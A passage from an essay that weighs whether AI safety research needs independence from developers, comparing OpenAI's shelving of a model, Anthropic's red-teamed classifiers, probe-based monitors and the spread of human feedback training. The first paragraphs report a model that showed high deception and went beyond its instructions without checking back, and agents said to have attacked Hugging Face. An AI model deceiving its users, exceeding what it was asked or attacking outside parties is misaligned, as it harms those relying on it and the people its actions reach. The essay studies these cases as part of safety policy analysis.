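The best evidence against the need for independence comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns during testing. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

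This is a clearer effect on a release than METR or Goodfire can yet point to. OpenAI's researchers could test the model early, and they worked for the people who could stop its release. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents should be required before a developer continues any major run of reinforcement learning on its most advanced models.

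But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Few businesses want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and the company was already under scrutiny because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. We can infer less from the decision about what OpenAI would do with a model that served customers well but put other people at risk. Outsiders also can't tell how often internal tests raised similar concerns and managers went ahead anyway. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision led to a delay and one abandoned product.

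Anthropic combined the two approaches for the classifiers. It built and ran the system, while the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, tried to break various versions of it. These outside testers needed Anthropic's cooperation but did not have to own the safeguard, and Anthropic published the main account of the results.

### Adoption or profit

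Chesbrough measured Xerox's spin-offs by their financial performance. By that standard, human feedback training was partly a missed opportunity for OpenAI, because rivals used the published method to build competing products. Xerox's critics make a similar complaint about the windows and icons that Apple adopted. The comparison is limited, however, because developers of a safety method usually want rivals to use it.

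Amodei's case for keeping safety research inside a leading developer relies on other companies adopting its methods. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic publishes its methods, other companies adopt them, and those that don't find it harder to hire. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own recollection, and the argument justifies the strategy of the company he runs. He also concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

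He doesn't think setting an example is enough. In the November essay he argues that the rules have to bind everyone, because a single company that refuses to take part could put the public at risk. Stanton reports that in the meantime Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, and has delayed training its next model from November to January. Publication alone is unlikely to get rivals to adopt a two-month delay, because it would set them back far more than copying an inexpensive classifier.

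Probes offer some support for Amodei's view. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's models, cites research by Cunningham and others showing that a low-compute probe followed by a language model works nearly as well as using the language model every time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system at OpenAI that first checks whether a conversation touches on a dangerous subject. Three competing developers have therefore worked on similar designs without a spin-off or a common supplier. They may not have learned the idea from each other, because engineers have put low-compute filters before more demanding ones since at least 2001, when researchers used them to find objects in images.

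Wide adoption can also be a misleading measure of safety. Human feedback training made chatbots easier to sell, and their success drew more money into building stronger models. Christiano considered this objection in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and still judged the work worthwhile. He thought other techniques would soon have made the models commercially useful anyway, and that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face more sudden progress. If he is right, OpenAI got a safer product a little sooner, but otherwise the most widely adopted safety method so far may have increased the danger it was meant to reduce, which sales and user numbers don't measure.
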